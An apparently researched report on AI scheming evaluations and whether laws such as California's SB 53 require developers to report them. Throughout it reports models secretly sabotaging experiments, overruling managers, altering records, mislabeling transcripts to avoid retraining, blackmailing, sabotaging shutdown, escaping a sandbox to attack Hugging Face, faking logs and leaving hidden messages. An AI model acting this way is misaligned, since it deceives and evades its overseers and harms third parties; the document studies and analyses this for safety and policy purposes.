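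OpenAI's tests for scheming most resembled the blackmail study. Working with Apollo Research, OpenAI had built 13 simulated tasks that gave a model a reason to break a rule and a chance to lie about it. In one, an agent got access to a restricted tool by promising not to use it, then found that using it would produce a much better outcome. In another, the agent had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have succeeded. OpenAI ran each task 100 times. On average, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, while o4-mini and the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4 did poorly.

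OpenAI had developed nearly all of these tasks by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. It warned readers not to treat the results as representative of real-world misbehavior or draw sweeping conclusions from them. It also found that its automatic grader had wrongly marked some of Claude's answers to jailbreak prompts as failures.

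Anthropic and OpenAI each published results in which the other's models sometimes did better than its own. This makes their findings more believable than those of a test in which the tester's own models always do best. The two companies also showed each other their results before publication to prevent misunderstandings, which outside testers don't always do for developers.

### The case studies of summer 2026

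A year after the blackmail study, Lynch and colleagues published a follow-up on Anthropic's research blog. Two of its five authors work at Anthropic and one at UK AISI. The team looked for new failures in models from six developers, using an automated auditor to act out each scenario. For their main comparisons, they ran a scenario 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5 classified the outcomes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs of a scenario in which it was a research agent whose managers had overruled its ethical objections. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one hidden change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none.

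The models were more honest than obedient. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of the eleven other models in this test blocked or altered the experiment without permission, and told the team it had done so, in between 2 and 13 of its 20 runs. A customer would still object to an agent that overrules its managers, but managers who know about a change can reverse it, which they can't do if the agent has hidden it.

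Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. With only 20 runs, a standard statistical calculation gives a range of about 34% to 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's true rate of hidden sabotage in this scenario, and an upper limit of about 16% for a model that showed none.

The way Lynch and colleagues searched for failures is a bigger problem than the number of runs, but it can't explain the result for Claude Opus 4.5. They had refined the scenario mainly against that model and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet Claude Opus 4.5 never acted covertly. This makes the difference between the two models harder to dismiss, though it applies to only one situation.

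Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better in the scenario about the startup founder who wanted to hide a payment to himself. It altered company records in 6 of 20 runs, compared with 20 for DeepSeek V4, 19 for Grok 4.3 and 17 for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Grok 4.3 had been among the models least likely to interfere with the experiment, perhaps because it tends to do what its user asks, a tendency that becomes harmful when the user is committing fraud.

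Claude models did worst in a third test, in which they judged other models. Each judge read transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and labeled the behavior compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was non-compliant, but the judge was told that this label would help train future models to stop refusing. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

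When Lynch and colleagues reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, so its errors weren't just misunderstandings of the task. They caution that they chose transcripts about issues on which Claude models tend to show concern, which biases the comparison with other companies' models against Claude. The result also bears on the 2025 exchange, in which Claude scored OpenAI's models. Those scores may be fine, since there is no sign that the judges treated them as likely to affect training. But a tester that uses its own model as the judge would be wise to check some results with another company's model, or with people.

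### The criticism from UK AISI researchers

Summerfield and colleagues, who argued that the blackmail study provides little evidence about propensity, also think that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes. They discuss a widely repeated story in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to block bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

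They also complain that many studies have no proper control condition. Models make mistakes, so imperfect behavior alone doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers need to know how often the same behavior occurs when the model has no reason to scheme.

Neither complaint weakens the blackmail study much. Anthropic counted results over 100 runs per model, and its control versions show that the blackmail depended on a threat or a conflict. The complaint about propensity is more serious, because those controls compare one invented office with another and can't show how often the behavior would occur in a real one.

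Lynch has defended the study as a deliberately shocking demonstration. Sören Mindermann, a coauthor, told Transformer that the criticisms apply less broadly than a quick reading of the paper by Summerfield and colleagues suggests. Summerfield and colleagues also say that not every criticism applies to every study. Mindermann agreed that machine learning researchers need better training in experimental design, but he thinks the field will also keep needing faster, less rigorous work because models change so quickly.

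Evan Hubinger welcomed the paper and accepted much of it. He agreed that a study that estimates how likely a behavior is must have careful controls. But he classed the blackmail study as red-teaming, a deliberate search for failures. A red team tries to disprove a claim such as "this model always follows its developer's rules," and a single failure can disprove it.

Hubinger's account describes well what the study can establish, but the study's presentation partly undermined it. Anthropic published charts of blackmail rates by model and wrote that most models showed "at least some propensity to blackmail." Readers could reasonably take that as a claim about how the models tend to behave. Bowman and colleagues later advised treating the results as existence proofs, which fits Hubinger's account better.

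The two sides disagree more sharply about the words used to describe models. Summerfield and colleagues object when researchers describe models as willing to cause harm intentionally, since a model can play many roles and may have no stable character behind them. Hubinger replies that such words can accurately describe the role a model is playing. He adds that the safety of the default assistant role matters a great deal because users mostly interact with that role.

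### Later scores on the blackmail test

Lynch and colleagues report that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 0% of runs, compared with 79% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, in the main version of the 2025 study. This appears to be a large improvement within a few months.

However, the newer model may have recognized the test. Anthropic published the test's code, and newspapers around the world covered the story, so later models were probably trained on text about it. To investigate, Anthropic researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent awareness of being tested, and the blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

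The increase to 7% suggests that the perfect score was partly due to the model recognizing the test. But 7% is still far below 79%, so most of the improvement seems to have another cause, presumably better training. This conclusion depends on how well the suppression worked. If some awareness remained, the true rate could be higher than 7%. The suppression may also have disrupted other parts of the model's reasoning, in which case some of the increase had nothing to do with awareness.

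A model that would never blackmail Kyle might still misbehave in a slightly different situation. Newer Claude models still failed some of the 2026 tests. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 altered the founder's records in 8 of 20 runs. These failures didn't involve blackmail, so they don't show that the blackmail problem remains, but they do show that progress on one famous scenario doesn't fix misbehavior in general. A more convincing test would offer an opportunity for blackmail in a setting the developer had not seen. Outside testers are well placed to write one.

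### How the developers responded

OpenAI responded to Anthropic's August findings in the report it released the same day. It acknowledged that several areas had room for improvement and said these generally matched its existing research priorities. It said GPT-5, which it had released after the tests, had significantly improved on misuse and sycophancy. It also said it tracked deception, power-seeking and self-preservation through its own safety policy and with outside partners such as Apollo Research.

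OpenAI treated the findings mainly as guidance for research and for its next models. Its list of lessons from the exchange doesn't include checking whether existing customers had encountered the same behavior. Anthropic responded similarly, saying that OpenAI's tests had taught it about its models' limitations and reporting progress on misuse and sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. It had also recently changed the system prompts in a product already in use, and it expected the changes to reduce sycophancy for many users.

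It is harder to establish how the other developers responded. Nolan's article on the blackmail study includes no comment from Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek, but it was published within days of the study, and they may have responded later. According to Transformer, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on scheming "skip basic scientific rigor," but that was one employee's opinion of the field, not a company response to Gemini's 95% result in the blackmail study.

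Google DeepMind's work on shutdown resistance is a better example of a developer investigating an outside finding. Anthropic released the code for its blackmail study, so the other developers could investigate that result in the same way.

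## Whether California's exception for evaluations covers outside testers

The developers discussed so far decided for themselves how to respond to outsiders' findings. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, removes some of that choice by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. One kind involves a model deceiving its developer, with an exception for evaluations. It is unclear whether this exception covers outside testers, but developers probably would not have to report findings like the shutdown and blackmail results either way.

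### The four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
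- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," and the way it happens must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, so only it could cover a simulated scenario. Summaries of the law sometimes omit this category. For example, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists only the other three, so its readers might conclude that a harmless test could never be reportable.

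The exception for evaluations applies only to the deception category. If a model escaped its operators' control during an evaluation and somebody died as a result, the developer would have to report it, whatever the evaluation was for.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

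- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

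### The broad reading

The exception refers to "an evaluation" without specifying who must run it. On the broad reading, it therefore covers any test designed to elicit the behavior, whether OpenAI, Palisade or a student with an API account runs it.

The wording favors reading the exception to cover outside testers. The sentence containing the exception mentions the frontier developer twice, so the drafters could easily have limited the exception to the developer's own evaluations. Elsewhere, the Act recognizes that outsiders also evaluate models. Large developers must disclose how far "third-party evaluators" took part in their risk assessments, and a developer has not "deployed" a model if it gives a third party access mainly to evaluate it.

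The broad reading also fits the phrase "designed to elicit," because deception that a tester set out to produce is weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, whether or not the tester works for the developer.

If the exception covered only a developer's own tests, it could produce results that lawmakers seem unlikely to have wanted. In its blackmail study, Anthropic tested its own models and its rivals'. Under this narrow reading, if the scenario had met every other requirement in the Act, Google would have had to report Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95% blackmail rate, but Anthropic would not have had to report Claude Opus 4's 96%.

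Lawmakers knew about such tests. In its September analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the Claude blackmail test and a study in which models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. The committee said these behaviors, seen "in research settings", were a reason for concern about what AI might do elsewhere. It did not suggest that developers would have to report them. This supports the broad reading only modestly, because the discussion was background for legislators and is not part of the law.

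### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the exception exists to protect developers' own safety testing. A developer that had to report itself each time a stress test exposed deception would have a reason to run fewer stress tests. This concern is weaker when an outside tester runs the test, because the developer doesn't decide whether the test happens. Customers are also already using the model, and the same deception could be going unnoticed there.

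The Legislature directed that the Act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes." The Legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment and to help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. If a university group found that a released model could disable its developer's monitoring, state officials would presumably want to know.

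These reasons support writing a narrow exception more than they suggest that California's Legislature wrote one. Liberal construction helps a court choose between possible meanings of an unclear phrase, and "an evaluation" is not especially unclear. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and a court might hesitate to impose one based on a limit to the exception that isn't in the text. Developers can also refuse outside testers early access or close their accounts, and a duty to report the testers' results would give them a reason to do so.

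One possible compromise is that the exception covers the developer and any testers it invites, such as Apollo Research or UK AISI, but not people who simply buy access. The definition of "deploy" partly supports this, since it refers to third parties that receive a model for evaluation. However, the exception doesn't use those words, and it would sometimes be hard to tell which testers it covers. For example, Lynch and colleagues published their 2026 case studies on Anthropic's blog, but only two of the five worked at Anthropic.

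Under neither reading would the exception cover the same deception in ordinary use. For example, a tester's paper might lead OpenAI to search its records and find that a model had deceived the company in the same way during a customer's project. Because that deception happened outside any evaluation, OpenAI would have to report it if it met the other requirements.

### The drafting history

The exception was already in the bill by July 2025, in nearly the same words, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee doesn't explain in either of its analyses whose evaluations the exception covers.

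The rest of the definition became much narrower. The July version would have required developers to report any deception that subverted their controls outside such an evaluation, whether or not it showed a catastrophic risk. It also covered theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and loss of control even if it only damaged property. By September 5, amendments had limited the deception category to cases that showed a catastrophic risk, and the weights and loss-of-control categories to cases of death or bodily injury. The committee listed the narrower incident categories among changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

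These amendments made the exception less important. In the July version, the exception was the main reason a successful deception test was not a reportable incident. In the final version, most such tests would not be reportable even without the exception, because they would not meet the catastrophic-risk requirement.

State guidance had not resolved this question by August 2026. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, repeated parts of the law without interpreting the exception. The most detailed legal analysis of the deception category, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), concerns a developer's internal test, so it doesn't have to address whose evaluation counts. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define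 critical safety incidents identically, so the same uncertainty exists there. With so little other guidance, the broad reading seems better because it fits the law's wording.

### An evaluation designed to elicit something else

A harder case is a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else. OpenAI's models did something like this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers.

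KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their view fits the statute better. The exception requires an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior," which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.

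It is less clear how closely the behavior must match what the test was designed to elicit. For example, a tester might check whether a model will lie about finishing a task, and the model might instead alter the logs that its developer uses to monitor it. The developer could argue that both are deception, so the test was designed to elicit both. A regulator could reply that the test was designed to elicit only lying. If courts accept the developer's general description, the exception will cover most safety tests, but if they require an exact match, it will not apply whenever a model does something nobody expected. Requiring an exact match might be good, since unexpected behavior is probably what a regulator most wants to hear about, but it would make developers' duties harder to predict.

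The same problem can arise in outside tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, found that models often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena describe a model that METR asked to update a web app. The model produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. If METR designed that task to measure programming ability, even the broad reading would not exempt the result. The developer still wouldn't have to report it, because the model deceived METR, not the developer, and the fake app created no risk of a catastrophe.

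At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Mission Local didn't report which requirement the attack failed to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

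They also doubted whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because the public accounts available in July did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when METR published an investigation. Mission Local reports that it found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow spoke before this was published, so his statement may not reflect it. But if OES decided the case on catastrophic risk, the new evidence might not change the answer.

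### The shutdown and blackmail findings

The original shutdown and blackmail studies date from 2025, before the Act took effect, so they could not have triggered its reporting duty. The table shows how the deception category would apply to the same results today.

| Requirement | o3 sabotages a shutdown script | Claude Opus 4 blackmails an executive |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Depends on the computing power used in training | Depends on the computing power used in training |
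| Deceptive techniques | Doubtful, because changing a script is not necessarily deceptive | Doubtful, because an open threat is coercion |
| Against the developer | Probably not, because Palisade ran the test | Probably not, because the target was an invented executive |
| To subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Probably not, because the shutdown script was Palisade's | Probably not, because the invented company was replacing the model |
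| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior | No on the broad reading, possibly yes on the narrow one | No on either reading, because Anthropic tested its own model |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Very doubtful | Very doubtful |

An outside tester often can't check even the first requirement, because it may not know how much computing power went into a model.

The requirement that the deception be "against the frontier developer" is hard for most outside tests to meet. When o3 sabotaged Palisade's script, it interfered with Palisade's control over a machine. Someone could argue that o3 also defied OpenAI, which had trained it to follow instructions, but the requirement would exclude very little if a model acted against its developer whenever it disobeyed a customer.

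One of Lynch and colleagues' 2026 tests comes closer. Claude models mislabeled transcripts after learning that correct labels would help train future models to stop refusing certain instructions. A model that did this in Anthropic's real training process could undermine the company's control over its next model, which sounds much more like deception against a developer. But the test was designed to see whether models would do this, so the broad reading would exempt it. It would also be hard to connect the wrong labels to a catastrophe.

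The other major obstacle is that the Act requires a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on the scale it defines. Both findings resemble conduct that the Act lists, since blackmail is a form of extortion and a model that resists shutdown is arguably evading its user's control. But a threat to one executive is far below the Act's scale, and Palisade's test used math problems that couldn't have hurt anyone.

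A regulator could answer that a harmless test can still demonstrate a serious risk. If a model resists shutdown to finish a math exercise, it might also resist while running equipment that many lives depend on. This argument is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the behavior carries over to such settings. That is harder to show because clearer instructions removed most of the resistance in the follow-up studies. If a real break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, it is very unlikely that blackmail in a made-up scenario would.

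Arnold and Llerena criticize this approach because regulators often need the information in a report to tell whether an event shows increased risk. Their proposal would require developers to report deception or loss of control even without the additional conditions. This is a good argument for changing the law, but developers don't have to follow the proposal until the Legislature adopts it.

### Reports from the public

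Outsiders don't have to wait for a developer to report. The Act requires OES to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, and Cal OES links to a portal where they can file confidentially. The reporting system must include four pieces of information:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
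- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A researcher at Palisade or a university could use this route, because the Act doesn't exclude testers from "the public" or require the developer's permission. The researcher could easily provide the date and description. If they tested the model through the ordinary API, they would normally answer no to the question about internal use.

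The tester would have more trouble explaining why the result qualifies. To report o3, the tester would have to explain how sabotaging Palisade's script deceived OpenAI and increased the risk of a disaster. An honest tester might conclude that it did neither. The Act has no separate category for hazards, so the tester would have to either claim that a critical safety incident had occurred or use the reporting system for something other than its intended purpose. The four required items also don't include the model's version or instructions for reproducing the result, although the tester could put these in the description.

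OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. CalMatters (2025) notes that people can't obtain the contents of companies' reports through public records requests. The Act's exemption appears to cover reports from the public as well, though testers can still publish their own findings. OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027, as the first due date. The summary will anonymize and combine the reports, so a tester may not be able to tell whether OES acted on a particular one.

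Reporting is riskier for testers whom the developer pays. The July 2025 version of the bill would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside assessors from telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic risk. Later amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that this left red-teamers and auditors without them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that evaluation providers are not protected from retaliation for reporting. A contractor could therefore lose future work by going to OES. A tester with an ordinary account has less to lose, but the developer could close the account.

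### Enforcement and possible changes

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Mission Local reports that by September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the OpenAI attack. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act, and only against developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't.

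In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If the Legislature removed the catastrophic-risk requirement, as Arnold and Llerena propose, many more deception tests could be reportable unless the exception for evaluations covered them. In that case, the Legislature should specify whose evaluations the exception covers.

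Federal law could also change the rules. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and OES may let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead if it is at least as strict. According to Mission Local, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of September 2026.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The required review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident, so it may leave the exception unchanged.

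## When published research makes a developer legally aware

Under SB 53, the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from the day the developer discovers it. Even if a test result counted as such an incident, a researcher posting it online would not by itself start the deadline. New York, Illinois and the European Union use other triggers, and the difference in wording can change the due date by weeks.

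Whether a finding is a reportable event and when the developer learned of it are separate questions, though people who say that a published paper puts a developer on notice often merge them. Awareness starts a deadline only if there is something to report. If Anthropic repeated its blackmail study today, it would know about every threat as soon as it read the results, but it would almost certainly have nothing to report, because the threatened executive is fictional.

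Under SB 53, a company can know that its model is dangerous without having to tell the state. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Act doesn't require companies to report "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects certain employees who disclose such a danger, but the company's duty to report begins only with a critical safety incident.

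New York originally came closer to treating evidence of danger as an event in itself. The first version of its RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, required developers to report "safety incidents," which JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes as events that provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the example of a model that autonomously does something other than what a user requested. Under that wording, a convincing test might have been both the event and the evidence of increased risk, although the potential harm still had to be very large.

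That version never took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an amendment the governor signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original text with California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the exception for evaluations. The amendment therefore removed the wording that would have most supported the notice view.

### What starts each deadline

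| Rules | What starts the deadline | Time to report | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Learning enough facts for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
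| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Establishing a causal link to a serious incident, or that a link is reasonably likely | Immediately, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | No specific trigger | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2, 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | For developers that sign it |

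The three states also have a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious physical harm, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### Discovery and reasonable belief

The reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced on the legal research site CounselStack, does not define "discovering." A developer that reads an outside researcher's preprint has learned only of a claim, so it could argue that it discovers an incident when its own staff confirm the claim. A regulator could reply that convincing evidence is enough, because otherwise a developer could postpone its deadline by postponing the check. The second reading seems better when the evidence is detailed, but this is an inference, since no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question.

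The statute counts the 15-day reporting deadline from discovery of the incident, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its synopsis of the bill that reports are due within 15 days "of the incident." Under the committee's wording, the deadline could pass before anyone at the company knew about the incident. Counting from discovery avoids this, but it gives a slow or incurious developer more time.

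New York's trigger is easier to meet. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses only the second trigger. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

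A reasonable belief requires less than certainty, so either state's deadline can start before the developer has reproduced the reported behavior. The test also seems to be objective. Once the developer learns the facts, the deadline starts if they would support a reasonable belief, and its staff's doubts may not prevent that. For example, a safety team that read complete transcripts of an incident and dismissed them without checking would probably have learned enough to start the deadline.

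New York's deadline probably runs from whichever of the two events joined by "or" comes first. A developer might argue that the "or" lets it wait for its own determination, but that argument is unlikely to succeed, because a developer could then avoid the deadline by never making one.

Seventy-two hours is too short to reproduce many findings, so some reports will turn out to be wrong. However, Illinois and New York both let developers amend their reports and exempt the reports from public records requests, which limits the harm from a mistaken report. Failing to report is riskier because the Illinois law and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, allow penalties against large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

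### Harm and causation in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

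Unlike the OECD's definitions, the Act has no category for events that could plausibly lead to harm, so a simulated scenario that hurts nobody is not a serious incident, even if the developer knows about it. But the Act also doesn't have California's minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. If an email agent used a real executive's private messages to threaten him, the threat would fall far below California's threshold, but the developer might have to report it in the EU, either for serious harm to his health or because the agent broke data protection law. It is uncertain whether one threat would be serious enough in the EU.

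Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link," according to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). It must in any case report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of fundamental rights.

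The likelihood in this rule concerns the cause of a harm that has already happened, so the rule doesn't let a regulator require a report for harm that is only reasonably likely in the future. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the trigger slightly more broadly, as awareness of a "potentially serious incident," and notes that the provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

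Published research can greatly affect whether a developer has reason to think its model caused an incident. Suppose an executive receives an anonymous threat and his company blames a hacker. The developer of the company's email agent learns of the threat from a customer complaint but has no reason to suspect its model. Then a paper shows the same model writing nearly identical threats in tests. The paper could make the link between the model and the real threat reasonably likely, even though it does not itself describe a serious incident. In New York and Illinois, a paper could similarly give the developer the last fact it needed for a reasonable belief.

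The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that an incident or malfunction can include unexpected behavior by an AI system. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) adds that an indirect causal link is enough. Both points make it easier to report behavior that nobody programmed, but harm is still required.

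According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) page, Article 73 was to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says it will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. In August 2026 the bank still listed the Commission's guidance as a draft.

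### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, whether or not a customer's use is high-risk. Article 55 of the Act requires them to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay," relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a separate template for these reports, and act legal notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

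Article 55's duty to keep track of information is broader than anything in the state laws' reporting sections. A developer can hardly keep track of incidents it never looks for. But Article 55 does not list where a developer must look, and "without undue delay" does not specify a number of days.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific. Its safety chapter, as published in July 2025, commits signatories to review outside sources, such as research papers, media reports, social media posts and incident databases, for information about serious incidents.

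The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm. Once a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The AI Office can revise the Code, so developers should check these deadlines against the current text.

The Code still doesn't require a report for every paper. Signatories review papers to find information about serious incidents, and a study of an invented company contains none. But the review makes it harder for a signatory to say later that it had never heard of a paper describing real harm.

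### Whose knowledge counts

The state laws impose their duties on the developer but don't specify which employees' knowledge counts as the company's, so most of the answer has to be inferred. The clearest case is an employee whose job includes dealing with critical safety incidents. California and Illinois already define such "covered employees" for their whistleblower protections, and a court could reasonably treat their knowledge as the company's.

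A recruiter who sees a post on X about the paper is a much weaker case for saying the developer is aware. A press officer is somewhere in between. She may not be able to judge whether a transcript shows a loss of control, but a careful company would expect her to pass on a reporter's call about one. US consumer product rules allow five working days for news to reach the right person, but the AI laws have no similar provision.

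It is harder for a frontier developer to claim ignorance of emails from testers, because all three states require frontier developers to publish a way to contact them. A company that leaves transcripts sent through that channel unread could argue that it has not yet learned the facts in them. That argument would probably excuse a delay of a few days, but not of months.

Developers sometimes know about a finding before it is published. Anthropic employees helped write Lynch and colleagues' 2026 case studies, so the company presumably knew about the Claude results before publication. If those results had been reportable, the blog post's publication date would have mattered for Google but not for Anthropic.

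The 15-day limit in Article 73 runs from the day when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. According to the definition that SpringLex reproduces, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A business customer clearly qualifies. A university laboratory that tests a high-risk system might also qualify, in which case the limit could start before its paper was public.

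The wording leaves room for a strict reading, under which a provider's deadline starts when a deployer learns of an incident, even if the provider hasn't. That would be harsh, and "where applicable" may refer only to cases in which the deployer itself has to report. Still, a provider would be wise to make sure its customers tell it about incidents quickly.

### A worked timeline

To see how these rules differ, suppose a released frontier model runs the conveyor belts in a warehouse. It ignores three commands to stop, and a belt crushes a worker's hand. The warehouse's operator blames a faulty switch. University researchers later study the logs and find that the model caused the injury.

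Outside researchers post a preprint on day 0, and a newspaper covers it on day 2. On day 5, the researchers email the developer the complete transcripts. The developer reproduces the behavior in its own laboratory on day 20.

This injury would probably be reportable under all of these laws. The state laws cover loss of control of a frontier model that causes bodily injury, and the EU law covers serious harm to health. This example assumes that all the rules already apply, that the developer also sells the warehouse system (since Article 73 binds the system's provider), and that the developer's safety staff first see the evidence in the email. The dates below are inferences from the wording of the laws.

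| Rules | Most likely start | First report due | Best argument for another date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Day 5 | Day 20 | The developer discovered the incident only when it reproduced the behavior, so the report is due on day 35 |
| New York | Day 5 | Day 8 | The developer made its determination on day 20, so the report is due on day 23 |
| Illinois | Day 5 | Day 8 | The press coverage already gave the developer enough facts, so the report was due on day 5 |
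| EU, high-risk systems | Day 5 | Immediately, and no later than day 20 | The warehouse's awareness counts, so the limit started earlier |
| EU, general-purpose models | Day 5 | Without undue delay, and by day 20 under the Code | A signatory that reviewed research papers should have known soon after day 0 |

Publication alone probably starts none of these deadlines. But if a safety researcher at the company reads the preprint on day 0, and it includes the logs, she learns the same facts that the email would have given her five days later. A report would then be due by day 3 in New York and Illinois, and by day 15 in California.

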